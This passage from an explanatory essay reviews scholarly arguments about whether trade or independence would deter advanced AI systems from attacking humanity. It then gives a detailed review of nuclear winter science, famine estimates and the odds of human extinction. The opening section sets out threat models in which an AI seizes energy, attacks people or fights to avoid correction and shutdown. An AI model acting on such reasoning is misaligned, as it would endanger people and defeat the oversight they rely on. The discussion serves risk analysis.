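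Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make many small trades instead of a contract not to start a war, which would be useless because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and then make another deal. In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

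This result is less secure than it looks because peace still depends on trust, as it did in Goldstein's stag hunt. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting for the next trade. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks people are more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 percent.

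Salib and Goldstein also ignore impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But even an endless series of trades might not be enough. If the AI valued each trade at 0.1 percent less than the one before, the whole series would be worth only 3,000 to it. Billions of trades a year would reduce this problem, because the AI would wait only a moment between them, but the gains would still have to be large and arrive fairly soon.

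Salib and Goldstein argue that people and AI could keep trading however capable AI became, even if it were better than people at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 of work, so she does better to pay an accountant $300. An AI short of chips might likewise hire people to look after its buildings so that it could use every chip for something more valuable.

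The argument that an AI would still need people works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They also set aside AI systems so powerful that they might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them. Mohseni adds that human work must be worth more to the AI than the resources people use. If people added 1 percent to an AI's output but needed 10 percent of its resources, it would do better without them.

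The limit on energy may matter more than Salib and Goldstein allow. Once an AI could make its own chips, the energy available would limit how many it could make and run. A nuclear war could make energy scarce sooner by destroying power stations and blocking sunlight. The survivors' labour would then be more useful for repairs, but they would be competing with the AI for energy.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and Israelis were more likely to vote for peace after an experiment let them trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. This supports trade as a way to reduce conflict between people, but in neither case could one side replace all the other's workers with machines.

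They also suggest that people could build a "dead hand" system that would destroy things the AI valued if the AI took over. This might deter an AI even after trade had stopped being worthwhile. The system would have to survive the AI's attack and never go off by mistake, and people would need to control something the AI could not easily replace.

### Whether an independent AI would have less reason to kill

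Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, also favours legal freedom for AI systems, so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. Mohseni reports Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. While an AI depends on workers, they can threaten it by going on strike or cutting its power, which gives it a motive to control them. An AI with its own power stations and robots would not face this threat. If its goals were limited, it would also gain little by taking the small share of resources that people need to live comfortably.

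Mohseni agrees for the case where people want only to live comfortably. But many would also want to be able to correct the AI or turn it off. The more likely they were to use that power, the more the AI would have to care about them to let them keep it. So even an AI with limited goals could have a reason to fight. An AI that always wanted more would have a reason to take people's land and energy even if they left it alone.

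The history of living things shows that partners can disappear when they are no longer needed, but don't always. Mohseni describes a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, after it gained another way to do an essential job they had done. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and cars replaced them. Yet horses did not die out, because people still liked to ride them and had no reason to kill the rest.

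Cotra describes a stage well beyond basic self-sufficiency, in which people would be worse than useless at any physical task and every country would rely on a fully automated military. AI systems would then not need human workers, and they could easily take over the world without a nuclear war if they wanted to. A war that damaged their factories would only set them back.

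## How nuclear winter works and how severe it could be

Nuclear winter could kill people who were far from any fighting and whom an AI had no reason to attack. Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. If enough soot from the fires rose above the weather, it would spread around the world, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests even in countries that no weapon had hit.

Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so every estimate of one comes from a chain of calculations. Researchers have to work out how many weapons hit cities, how much burns, how much soot forms, how high it rises, how much the Earth cools and how much food people lose. A mistake at any step affects the final estimate. Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the whole chain. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains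 no new modelling and leaves out radioactive fallout. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and in how people and societies would react.

### How many warheads could hit cities

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine countries had about 12,240 nuclear warheads in January 2025. Russia had about 5,460, the United States 5,180, China 600, France 290, Britain 225, India 180, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50. Roughly 9,600 were in military stockpiles, and the rest awaited dismantling. About 3,900 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and nearly 3,500 of those were American or Russian.

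Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than all countries now have combined. The committee thinks a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. It proposes that future models simulate wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion, and that they include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. A warhead that hits a missile silo on open grassland would burn much less material than one that hits a city.

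In the best-known worst case, 150 million tonnes (150 teragrams, or Tg) of soot enter the upper atmosphere. This assumes that the United States and Russia explode 4,400 warheads over cities, each nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That is about 900 more warheads than the two countries have ready to use. They could bring others out of storage, but they would have to aim almost all 4,400 at places that burn well. A war planned to kill as many people as possible might look like this, but an ordinary war between states probably would not.

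### How much soot the fires would make

The soot from a fire depends on four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned.

In the 1983 study that made nuclear winter famous, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated how much smoke burning suburbs would produce. They assumed that fires would cover 230,000 square kilometres with 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre, that half of the fuel would burn, and that about 3.4 percent of what burned would become smoke. This gave about 116 Tg of smoke, including 35 Tg of soot, the black carbon that absorbs sunlight most strongly.

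All four quantities are uncertain for a modern city, but fuel is especially important because it also affects how high the smoke rises. With enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which pulls in air from every side and sends it up in a single hot column. The National Academies committee reports an old rule of thumb that a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half of the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres a second, and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres.

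Hiroshima barely met the fuel condition, with an estimated 39 kilograms per square metre, while Hamburg had about 156 when Allied bombing caused a firestorm there in 1943. American cities average only 14 to 21. The table shows how much soot a hundred fires would produce if each covered about 11.65 square kilometres, as the Hiroshima firestorm did. It assumes that all the fuel burns and 1 percent of it becomes soot, roughly the share in the 1983 study's suburban fires.

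| Kind of area | Fuel, kg per square metre | Soot from 100 fires |
|---|---|---|
| American residential area | 13 | 0.15 Tg |
| Hiroshima in 1945 | 39 | 0.45 Tg |
| Hamburg in 1943 | 156 | 1.8 Tg |
| Dense modern city, at 11 tonnes of fuel per person | 220 | 2.6 Tg |

The last row uses a method by Owen Toon and colleagues, who estimated fuel from population. They assumed about 11 tonnes of fuel per person, which comes to 220 kilograms per square metre in a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre. A later study of Washington, D.C. found anything from 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

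Measurements inside buildings suggest that 220 kilograms of fuel per square metre may be too high for many districts. Surveyors in Kanpur, India, found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor in 35 residential buildings. If five-storey buildings like these covered half the ground, the district would have about 75 kilograms per square metre of ground. That is still enough for a firestorm, and this figure excludes vehicles, warehouses and fuel depots.

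A city with enough fuel may still not produce a firestorm. The fire at Nagasaki burned about a quarter as much area as the one at Hiroshima, perhaps because there was less fuel, hills shielded parts of the city from the heat, and open spaces stopped the flames. Collapsed buildings can also smother a fire at first, though they may burn later. Climate studies usually assume that every explosion causes a firestorm, which probably makes their soot estimates too high.

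### How soot gets above the weather

Smoke causes little lasting cooling if it stays in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, because rain washes most of it out within about a week. The stratosphere above has almost no rain, so smoke can stay there for years. The boundary between them is 7 to 8 kilometres up at the poles and 16 to 18 at the equator. Smoke from Hamburg rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. A plume that high over southern India would still be several kilometres below the stratosphere.

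Soot can climb higher in the atmosphere by absorbing sunlight, which warms the air around it and makes that air rise. Satellites tracked smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 as it climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. Black carbon made up only about 2.5 percent of that smoke, according to a model that reproduced the climb. Some nuclear war studies assume the smoke is pure black carbon, which would rise faster and higher and therefore stay up longer.

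The National Academies committee used the Australian fires to estimate how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The fires produced about 7.5 Tg of smoke particles, give or take 5, and about 1.1 Tg reached the stratosphere, give or take 0.9. Dividing the two central estimates gives a share of about 15 percent. The average share in the committee's simulation was higher, at 28 percent with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points, because the simulation included cases in which the fires made very little smoke, and those push the ratio up. The best modern test is therefore consistent with almost none of the smoke reaching the stratosphere or with more than half of it. City fires might also behave differently from forest fires.

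Weather would also affect how high the smoke rises. Water vapour gives off heat as it condenses, which can raise a plume by several kilometres, while strong winds mix in cool air and keep it lower. The same bomb on the same city could therefore have a much larger effect on the climate on a calm, humid day than on a dry, windy one.

Models disagree about how long the soot would stay up. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Michael Mills and colleagues found an e-folding time of 8.7 years, against 4 to 6.5 years in earlier work. This is the time it takes for the soot to fall to about 37 percent of its starting amount. If it falls steadily, the share left after t years is

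e^(−t/8.7),

or 56 percent after five years and 32 percent after ten. With an e-folding time of four years, only 29 percent would be left after five years and 8 percent after ten. The longer time could mean several extra years of failed harvests.

### The dispute over a war between India and Pakistan

Researchers have argued most about a war in which India and Pakistan explode a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007) found that such a war would cause significant cooling and less rain for years, because modern cities contain a lot of fuel and strong subtropical sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere. Mills and his colleagues, who assumed that the war would produce about 5 Tg of soot, later found much the same with a more complete model.

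A team at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, reached a very different conclusion in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018). The team simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire before calculating the effect on the climate. In their simulation, much less soot reached the stratosphere, temperatures changed only slightly and briefly, mostly around the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups, traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows the explosion.

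The Los Alamos team modelled its fire on a suburban part of Atlanta with a lot of open ground. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that this area had too little fuel for a firestorm and did not represent crowded Indian and Pakistani cities. They also thought the simulation ended too soon. It covered less than an hour, while the Hamburg fire took two to three hours to peak and burned for five or six.

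In *Reply to comment by Robock et al.*, Reisner and colleagues (2019) tried a much higher fuel load, about 726 kilograms per square metre. This did produce a firestorm, but only about a tenth of the fuel burned. They also argued that firestorms were less likely in concrete cities, because concrete buildings do not burn easily and the blast would knock many of them down.

Neither point refutes the original objection. Air may not have had time to reach the middle of such a dense fire, and the rest of the fuel might have burned later. Concrete buildings are full of furniture, paper and plastic, and the buildings farther from the explosion would still be standing. But the reply does show that soot does not increase in proportion to fuel, contrary to the assumption in simple calculations.

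*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) helps explain the difference. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the smoke plumes from the same war and fed their soot into a climate model. ZME Science reports that in the model, fires in dense city districts cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Fires in suburbs had little or no effect.

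The two camps disagree more about what would burn than about the atmosphere. Robock's side is probably right that a suburb of Atlanta is a poor stand-in for the centre of Karachi or Mumbai, but the Los Alamos team is probably also right that not all of a hundred explosions would cause full firestorms. A war of this size would therefore most likely cause some cooling, but less than the studies that assume 5 Tg of soot predict.

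Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, emphasizes that university researchers have usually found severe effects, while the weapons laboratories have usually played them down. If a nuclear attack would starve the attacker too, the argument for being able to strike first becomes much weaker, and Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in resisting that conclusion. He concedes that their critics are not politically neutral either. But a weapons laboratory also produced the estimate of 1 to 1.5 °C, and knowing who funded a study doesn't help anyone estimate how much fuel there is in Karachi.

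### How much darker and colder the world would get

Once soot is in the stratosphere, the physics is much less controversial. The amount of sunlight it blocks can be roughly estimated from its mass. Suppose that soot spreads evenly over the Earth and each gram blocks 5 square metres of light, a typical value. The share of sunlight blocked is then

1 − e^(−5m),

where m is the number of grams of soot above each square metre of the surface.

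| Soot in the stratosphere | Soot above each square metre | Sunlight blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 0.01 g | 5% |
| 47 Tg | 0.09 g | 37% |
| 75 Tg | 0.15 g | 52% |
| 150 Tg | 0.29 g | 77% |

This ignores the angle of the Sun and the way particles clump together, but it shows that more soot makes little difference once the sky is very dark. Halving the worst case from 150 to 75 Tg of soot would still leave the world with less than half of its sunlight. To rule out a terrible worst case, critics would have to show that the soot estimate is several times too high.

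*Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) is the main study of a war between the two countries. The researchers added 150 Tg of soot to a climate model that covers the atmosphere up to 140 kilometres and lets soot particles grow, then compared the results with an older simulation from a different model. In both, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by more than 8 °C, which is more than most estimates of how much colder the world was during the last ice age.

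Land would cool faster than the sea, with severe effects on farmland in the middle of continents. Toon reported in *New Nuclear Winter Simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model 4* that summer temperatures there stayed below freezing. Rainfall would also decrease, because less water evaporates from a colder surface. In the older simulation, worldwide rainfall fell by about 45 percent. In the newer one, soot left the atmosphere sooner, but temperature and rainfall fell even further in the first few years.

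The agreement between the two models makes the predicted cooling more believable, but it does not test the amount of soot, because the researchers set that at 150 Tg in both. The long-term effects are less certain than those in the first years. The oceans might stay colder for decades after the smoke cleared, but predictions of how they would respond rely on a single model of the whole Earth.

### From lost harvests to famine

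The most detailed study of food supplies after a nuclear war is *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, by Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022). They used simulated weather from six hypothetical wars to predict yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and catches of wild sea fish. They then worked out how many calories each country would have after eating its stored food. Across the six wars, surface temperatures fell by 1 to 16 °C, according to Globeistan's *Nuclear war between two nations could spark global famine*. The 16 °C figure is about twice the worldwide cooling in the Coupe study because it applies to farmland, which cools more than the ocean.

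After the smallest war the study simulated, crops produced about 7 percent fewer calories over the next five years. After the largest, production was down about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. The table gives the study's estimates of deaths in a world of 6.7 billion people, the population in 2010.

| Soot | Warheads on cities | Power of each | People killed directly | People starved by the end of year two |
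|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is between the United States and Russia. The 47 Tg war uses 500 warheads, more than the roughly 350 that India and Pakistan have now. In every row, famine kills many more people than the explosions do, and most of the dead live in countries that took no part in the war. In the last row, famine kills about four people in five, and whether the remaining billion could survive is a separate question.

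These death estimates come from dividing up the remaining food and don't predict how people would behave. Xia and her colleagues assumed that international trade would stop and that each country would give as many people as possible just enough to live on, about 1,900 calories a day, and everyone else nothing. Countries that import much of their food do very badly under these assumptions, even when there is enough food elsewhere to feed them.

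The assumption about trade matters most in the smaller wars. People now feed about a third of the calories in the world's crops to animals, so a loss of 7 percent need not starve anyone if people ate more of those crops themselves and countries kept trading. Governments might instead ban exports, as several did when food prices rose in 2008. No change in trade or diet could make up for a loss of 90 percent, though new crops or foods that need no sunlight might help some people. Xia and her colleagues found that wasting less food would do little.

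In other ways, the study is too optimistic. No country could ration food perfectly, and people would hoard it, fight over it or flee. Farmers would also run short of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts if the war stopped industry. The National Academies committee says researchers know little about how such sudden cooling would affect crops, livestock and fisheries, because most research on climate and farming is about gradual warming.

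In the 2025 study *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University simulated a single crop, maize, at more than 38,000 places under a similar range of soot loads. World maize production fell by about 7 percent in the mildest case and 80 percent in the worst. The result supports Xia's estimates of crop damage, although this study also starts from an assumed amount of soot.

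These uncertainties have a large combined effect because they multiply. If the United States and Russia used half of the 4,400 warheads, half of those hit places that burned well, and half as much soot as expected reached the stratosphere, the total would drop from 150 Tg to about 19 Tg. In Xia's table, a war that produces close to this much soot starves 926 million people. Nobody has measured these three fractions, and all of them are plausible, so famine after a full war between the two countries might kill one billion people or more than five billion.

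### Damage to the ozone layer

The soot would also destroy much of the ozone that protects living things from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Soot heats the stratosphere, by as much as 80 °C at some heights in some simulations, and the reactions that break down ozone go faster in warmer air. In one of them, a free oxygen atom hits an ozone molecule and the two become ordinary oxygen:

O + O₃ → 2O₂.

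Bardeen, Kinnison and their colleagues simulated ozone loss after two nuclear wars in *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2021). With 150 Tg of soot, ozone fell by up to 75 percent worldwide and up to 65 percent in the tropics, and took about 15 years to recover. With 5 Tg, it fell by 25 percent worldwide and took 12 years to recover.

Smoke would block ultraviolet light at first, so exposure would be worst later, as the sky cleared but before the ozone recovered. In the larger war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics would then stay above 35 for about four years. Doctors call anything above 11 extreme. People could protect themselves by covering up or staying indoors, but crops would remain exposed. In Shi's simulations, ultraviolet damage increased the worst loss of maize from 80 to 87 percent.

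Models of nuclear war may underestimate ozone loss because they do not yet include how smoke affects chlorine. Studies of the Australian fires suggest that smoke particles can turn harmless chlorine compounds in the stratosphere into forms that attack ozone. The models also tend to treat smoke as pure soot, which probably exaggerates the heating, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Where the science stands in 2026

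The National Academies committee did not say which side was right about the soot. Ross reports that the studies it reviewed largely agreed that a lot of smoke in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole world, but disagreed about whether that much would get there. The committee recommended that different teams run their models on the same wars and compare the results step by step, as climate scientists already do for global warming. It also wanted better maps of urban fuel and more measurements of smoke from burning buildings. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war* adds that the Academies asked researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and focus less on extreme cases.

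That is good advice for defence planning, but the risk of extinction depends on extreme cases. The Los Alamos result is only limited reassurance because it covers a hundred small bombs. Even if the average war between India and Pakistan turned out to be mild, we could infer little from that about the effects of thousands of warheads over the world's largest cities.

The United Nations is preparing its own assessment, the first since 1988. The General Assembly created a panel in December 2024 to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, including fallout, which the American committee left out. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that France, Russia and Britain voted against it, the United States abstained and China voted in favour. The 21 members of UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* consulted governments and outside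 experts in New York in April 2026 and had a session scheduled in Geneva for September. They are due to report in 2027.

Fire engineers have also begun to discuss the problem. The researcher Stephen Welch talked about it in an August episode of the Fire Science Show (2026), a podcast for specialists, and his topics included outdated Cold War fire data and the amount of fuel in modern cities. Measuring the soot from furniture, plastics and whole rooms burned in laboratories would reduce the uncertainty in one of the four quantities in the fire calculation, but it would not show whether a fire across ten square kilometres of a modern city would become a firestorm.

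## Whether anyone would survive a nuclear winter

A nuclear winter that starved five billion people would still be far from killing everyone. In the worst war in Xia's study, about a billion of the 6.7 billion people are still alive after two years. Humans would die out only if hunger, cold and whatever followed killed all of them too, including those on the best remaining farmland.

### How few people would be enough

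The table shows how many of today's 8.2 billion people would be left at various death rates.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

The minimum viable population is the smallest population with enough genetic variety to recover. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes. Conservation biologists often aim for several thousand when a wild species has to last for centuries, but even 8,200 survivors would be one in a million of today's population.

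A population can also fall below the minimum and recover. Rodriguez points out that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of some inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly. This is good evidence that inbreeding need not destroy a population, but weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because those ancestors lived among many other people who grew food and traded with them.

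Small groups are more likely to die from a failed harvest or an epidemic than from inbreeding. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the climate is undamaged. If a nuclear winter killed 90 percent of people, she thinks extinction within a generation would be very unlikely. If nuclear and biological weapons together killed 99.99 percent, she still thinks it would be fairly unlikely. She spent only a few hours on most parts of the question and calls her work a first step.

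80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the death of 99 percent of people, because it would also mean the loss of all future generations.

### Where crops might still grow

A nuclear winter would be more severe in some places than in others. Rodriguez cites models in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 °C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10 °C. The south has much less land, and its oceans release heat slowly. According to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, some climate studies suggest that southern island nations such as Australia and New Zealand would suffer less than countries on the northern continents.

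*No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different regions could withstand global catastrophes, also favours large islands. The sea keeps them warmer, and they can close their borders more easily. Small islands are less promising because their economies are rarely big enough to be self-sufficient.

Australia might even grow more food than usual. Vasco Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (2024) uses the data behind Xia's study to show Australia's main crops and sea fisheries producing 24 percent more than normal in the second year after the 150 Tg war. Australia grows mostly wheat, which can benefit from cooler weather in a hot country. The exact figure is not very reliable, because it comes from one set of simulations that leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. But Australia normally exports most of its wheat, so its harvest could shrink a lot and still feed Australians.

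About 32 million people live in Australia and New Zealand. If only they survived, the war would have killed 99.6 percent of humanity, and the survivors would number 32,000 times Rodriguez's upper figure for a viable population.

Feeding them would still be difficult. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* treats the loss of all New Zealand's trade, even with Australia, as the worst case to plan for. The country always has some food waiting for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, but this would soon run out. It has had no oil refinery since 2022, so its tractors and trucks would stop within months unless people rationed diesel strictly or made a substitute. *No Place to Hide?* lists fuel and medicine as the usual weak points of islands. These shortages could kill many people, but farmers fed New Zealand's much smaller population before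 they had tractors.

### Living on stored food, fish and foods that need little sunlight

People elsewhere might survive the darkest years on existing food. The world usually stores roughly 800 million tonnes of grain, and one person needs about 215 kilograms a year to get 2,000 calories a day. Rodriguez assumes that a nuclear war would destroy 55 percent of all supplies, because about that share of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to nuclear alliances. The remaining grain could feed 820 million people for about two years, or 82 million for twenty, if it didn't spoil and people could reach it.

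These are big conditions, since much of the grain is in China and a lot of it would be lost to rot and rats. Rodriguez herself estimates that stores of grain and other supplies would last between about a year and a decade after a war that killed 90 percent of people. She expects most survivors to use this time to learn how to farm, fish and find clean water.

There are good reasons to doubt that survivors would learn fast enough. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 well-equipped men died in the Arctic in the 1840s while the local Inuit lived there successfully. The men lacked knowledge the Inuit had, such as how to hunt seals through the ice. She looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that several such expeditions had lacked, and found nearly all of it, or a close substitute. This is weak evidence that survivors could learn in time, because reading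 about seal hunting is very different from doing it. Her better argument is that between one and two billion people already live by small-scale farming. Even if war or cold made this impossible for 90 percent of them, over 100 million would still have the skills and the land.

Fishing could support a smaller number. Boats now catch around 80 million tonnes of sea fish a year. If the catch fell by 95 percent, it would still provide enough calories for about four million people who ate nothing else.

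The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, studies foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* combines such foods into possible diets and finds no life-threatening deficiency, although some vitamins or minerals might run short. This result assumes that people have prepared and can increase production quickly. The same work predicts mass starvation if people have not prepared.

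Many of these foods need factories, electricity and transport, so they could save a very large number of people in countries the war had spared but would do little for a few thousand people living among ruins. They could therefore greatly reduce the death toll without changing the risk of extinction much. ALLFED's director, David Denkenberger, told Rodriguez that he did not expect the population to fall below the viable minimum even if the sky became very dark.

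Unequal access to food also makes extinction less likely, though it would be terrible for those left out. By Grilo's reading of Xia's results, food shared equally across the world in the second year of the 150 Tg war would provide about 1,080 calories per person per day, even if people ate all the edible animal feed and wasted nothing at home. An average body uses about 1,140 at rest. If food were shared this way, everyone would begin to starve, and rations would rise only as people died. In practice, some people would have enough food from the start because they lived near it, owned it or took it by force.

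### What could still kill the survivors

Conflict is the most obvious danger. Rodriguez expects people to fight over food until few enough are left to live on what remains, and then mostly to stop, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. This seems too confident, since people also fight from fear or revenge. But a war between hungry groups with rifles would be unlikely to reach every valley and island. Millions of people might try to reach the most promising refuges, such as New Zealand. They could overwhelm its food supply, or its people might use force to keep them out.

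Radiation would make some areas deadly but probably not all. Its level falls about tenfold each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. Rodriguez cites a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over 30 percent of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian weapons now total about 2,500 megatons, which would lower that share to 7.5 percent if the area shrank in proportion. Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian reactors might also melt down if their cooling failed. Australia has only one reactor, a small one used for research.

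Disease would be more dangerous without antibiotics, clean water or hospitals, although germs would spread more slowly once people stopped travelling. The loss of industry would kill people who depend on it, such as those who need insulin, and make every other problem harder to solve. But people lived without industry for nearly all of human history. Survivors would lack some of their ancestors' skills and have more crowded cities, but they would also have better tools, more books and a knowledge of germs.

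Damage to the ozone layer deserves more attention than Rodriguez gives it. Her argument for survival relies heavily on farms in the tropics and the south, and she expects ordinary farming to be possible again within ten years. But in Bardeen's simulation of the largest war, ozone took about 15 years to recover, so even after the cold eased, ultraviolet light could keep damaging crops and the plankton that fish depend on.

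Rodriguez's estimates also exclude a second catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption or another war soon after the first. A small population could stay vulnerable for a long time. At one percent growth a year, 1,000 people would need about 1,600 years to reach 8.2 billion, and preindustrial populations usually grew far more slowly. People could avoid extinction without rebuilding industry, but until their numbers recovered, a disaster that would kill only a tiny fraction of today's population could kill all of them.

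### Why many separate groups are hard to wipe out

If a catastrophe killed 99.99 percent of people, the survivors might be scattered in groups too small to last. Rodriguez calculates that bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, would need to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another band. Groups of 100 would need to search an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez ignores oceans and mountains, and assumes that people want to meet. Fear of disease might keep them apart for years, but probably not for a whole generation in every part of the world.

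Her main argument for survival is about probability. If n groups each have a chance p of dying out, and what happens to one has no effect on the others, the chance that all of them die out is

pⁿ.

The table applies this to 800,000 survivors.

| How the survivors live | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
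| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers 90 percent the highest reasonable estimate of the chance that a group of 10,000 people would die out, and 80 percent for a group of 100,000. So with enough groups, humanity would probably survive even if each one was very likely to die out.

The weakness is the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. Suppose there is also a one percent chance of something that kills every group at once. For the 800 groups of 1,000, this would raise the chance of extinction from 1 in 3,000 to just over one percent, about thirty times as high. Almost all the risk would then come from the shared cause, so having more groups would hardly reduce it. Rodriguez says that her sums understate the danger if the groups share the same risks. The cold would affect every group to some degree, unlike a local drought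 or flood. Even in 1931, the worst year for natural disasters in the past century, such disasters killed just under 0.2 percent of humanity.

### How likely forecasters think extinction is

Estimates of the chance that nuclear war kills everyone vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe over a hundred years is 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI. Both guesses include outcomes that people survive.

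In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) forecast such risks and then debated them. Humanity counted as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Grilo reports the median forecasts for nuclear war and converts them, along with Ord's guess, into yearly risks.

| Who made the estimate | Total risk from nuclear war | Average risk per year |
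|---|---|---|
| Ord (existential catastrophe) | 0.1% over 100 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 88 superforecasters | 0.074% by 2100 | 1 in 105,000 |
| 13 nuclear experts | 0.55% by 2100 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 14 experts on existential risk in general | 0.7% by 2100 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 58 experts in other fields | 0.19% by 2100 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Grilo | not given | 1 in 170 billion |

Many forecasters thought war and nuclear winter could hardly reduce humanity below 5,000 people. Some pointed to the highlands of Papua New Guinea and Pacific islands, which nobody would have much reason to bomb. Others noted that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer, though they would need supplies from outside. The median forecast of 0.074 percent looks high given these arguments, but it also has to cover scenarios the forecasters couldn't describe.

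There is little evidence that anyone can forecast such rare events. Grilo suspects that people choose numbers between 1 and 99 percent when they don't understand how something would happen. A forecaster may also have no feeling for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion. The tournament is more useful for its arguments than for its exact percentages.

### Why Grilo's estimate is so low

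Grilo puts the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion from 2025 to 2050. The superforecasters' yearly figure for the same period is about 600,000 times as high, and the nuclear experts' is 7 million times as high.

He starts with three probabilities. He takes a 1.31 percent yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war from forecasts on the website Metaculus. He then estimates a 4.22 percent chance that such a war leaves the world without enough food, using a simulation that varies the number of explosions, the share that hit cities and the soot they produce. For soot he draws on both the Los Alamos work and Toon's, whose figures, after his adjustments, differ by a factor of about 68. He also assumes that people would share food fairly and eat most of what now feeds animals, so that a shortage begins only at about 84 Tg. Finally, he gives a one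 in a million chance that such a shortage causes extinction. Multiplying these gives

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 in 10 billion.

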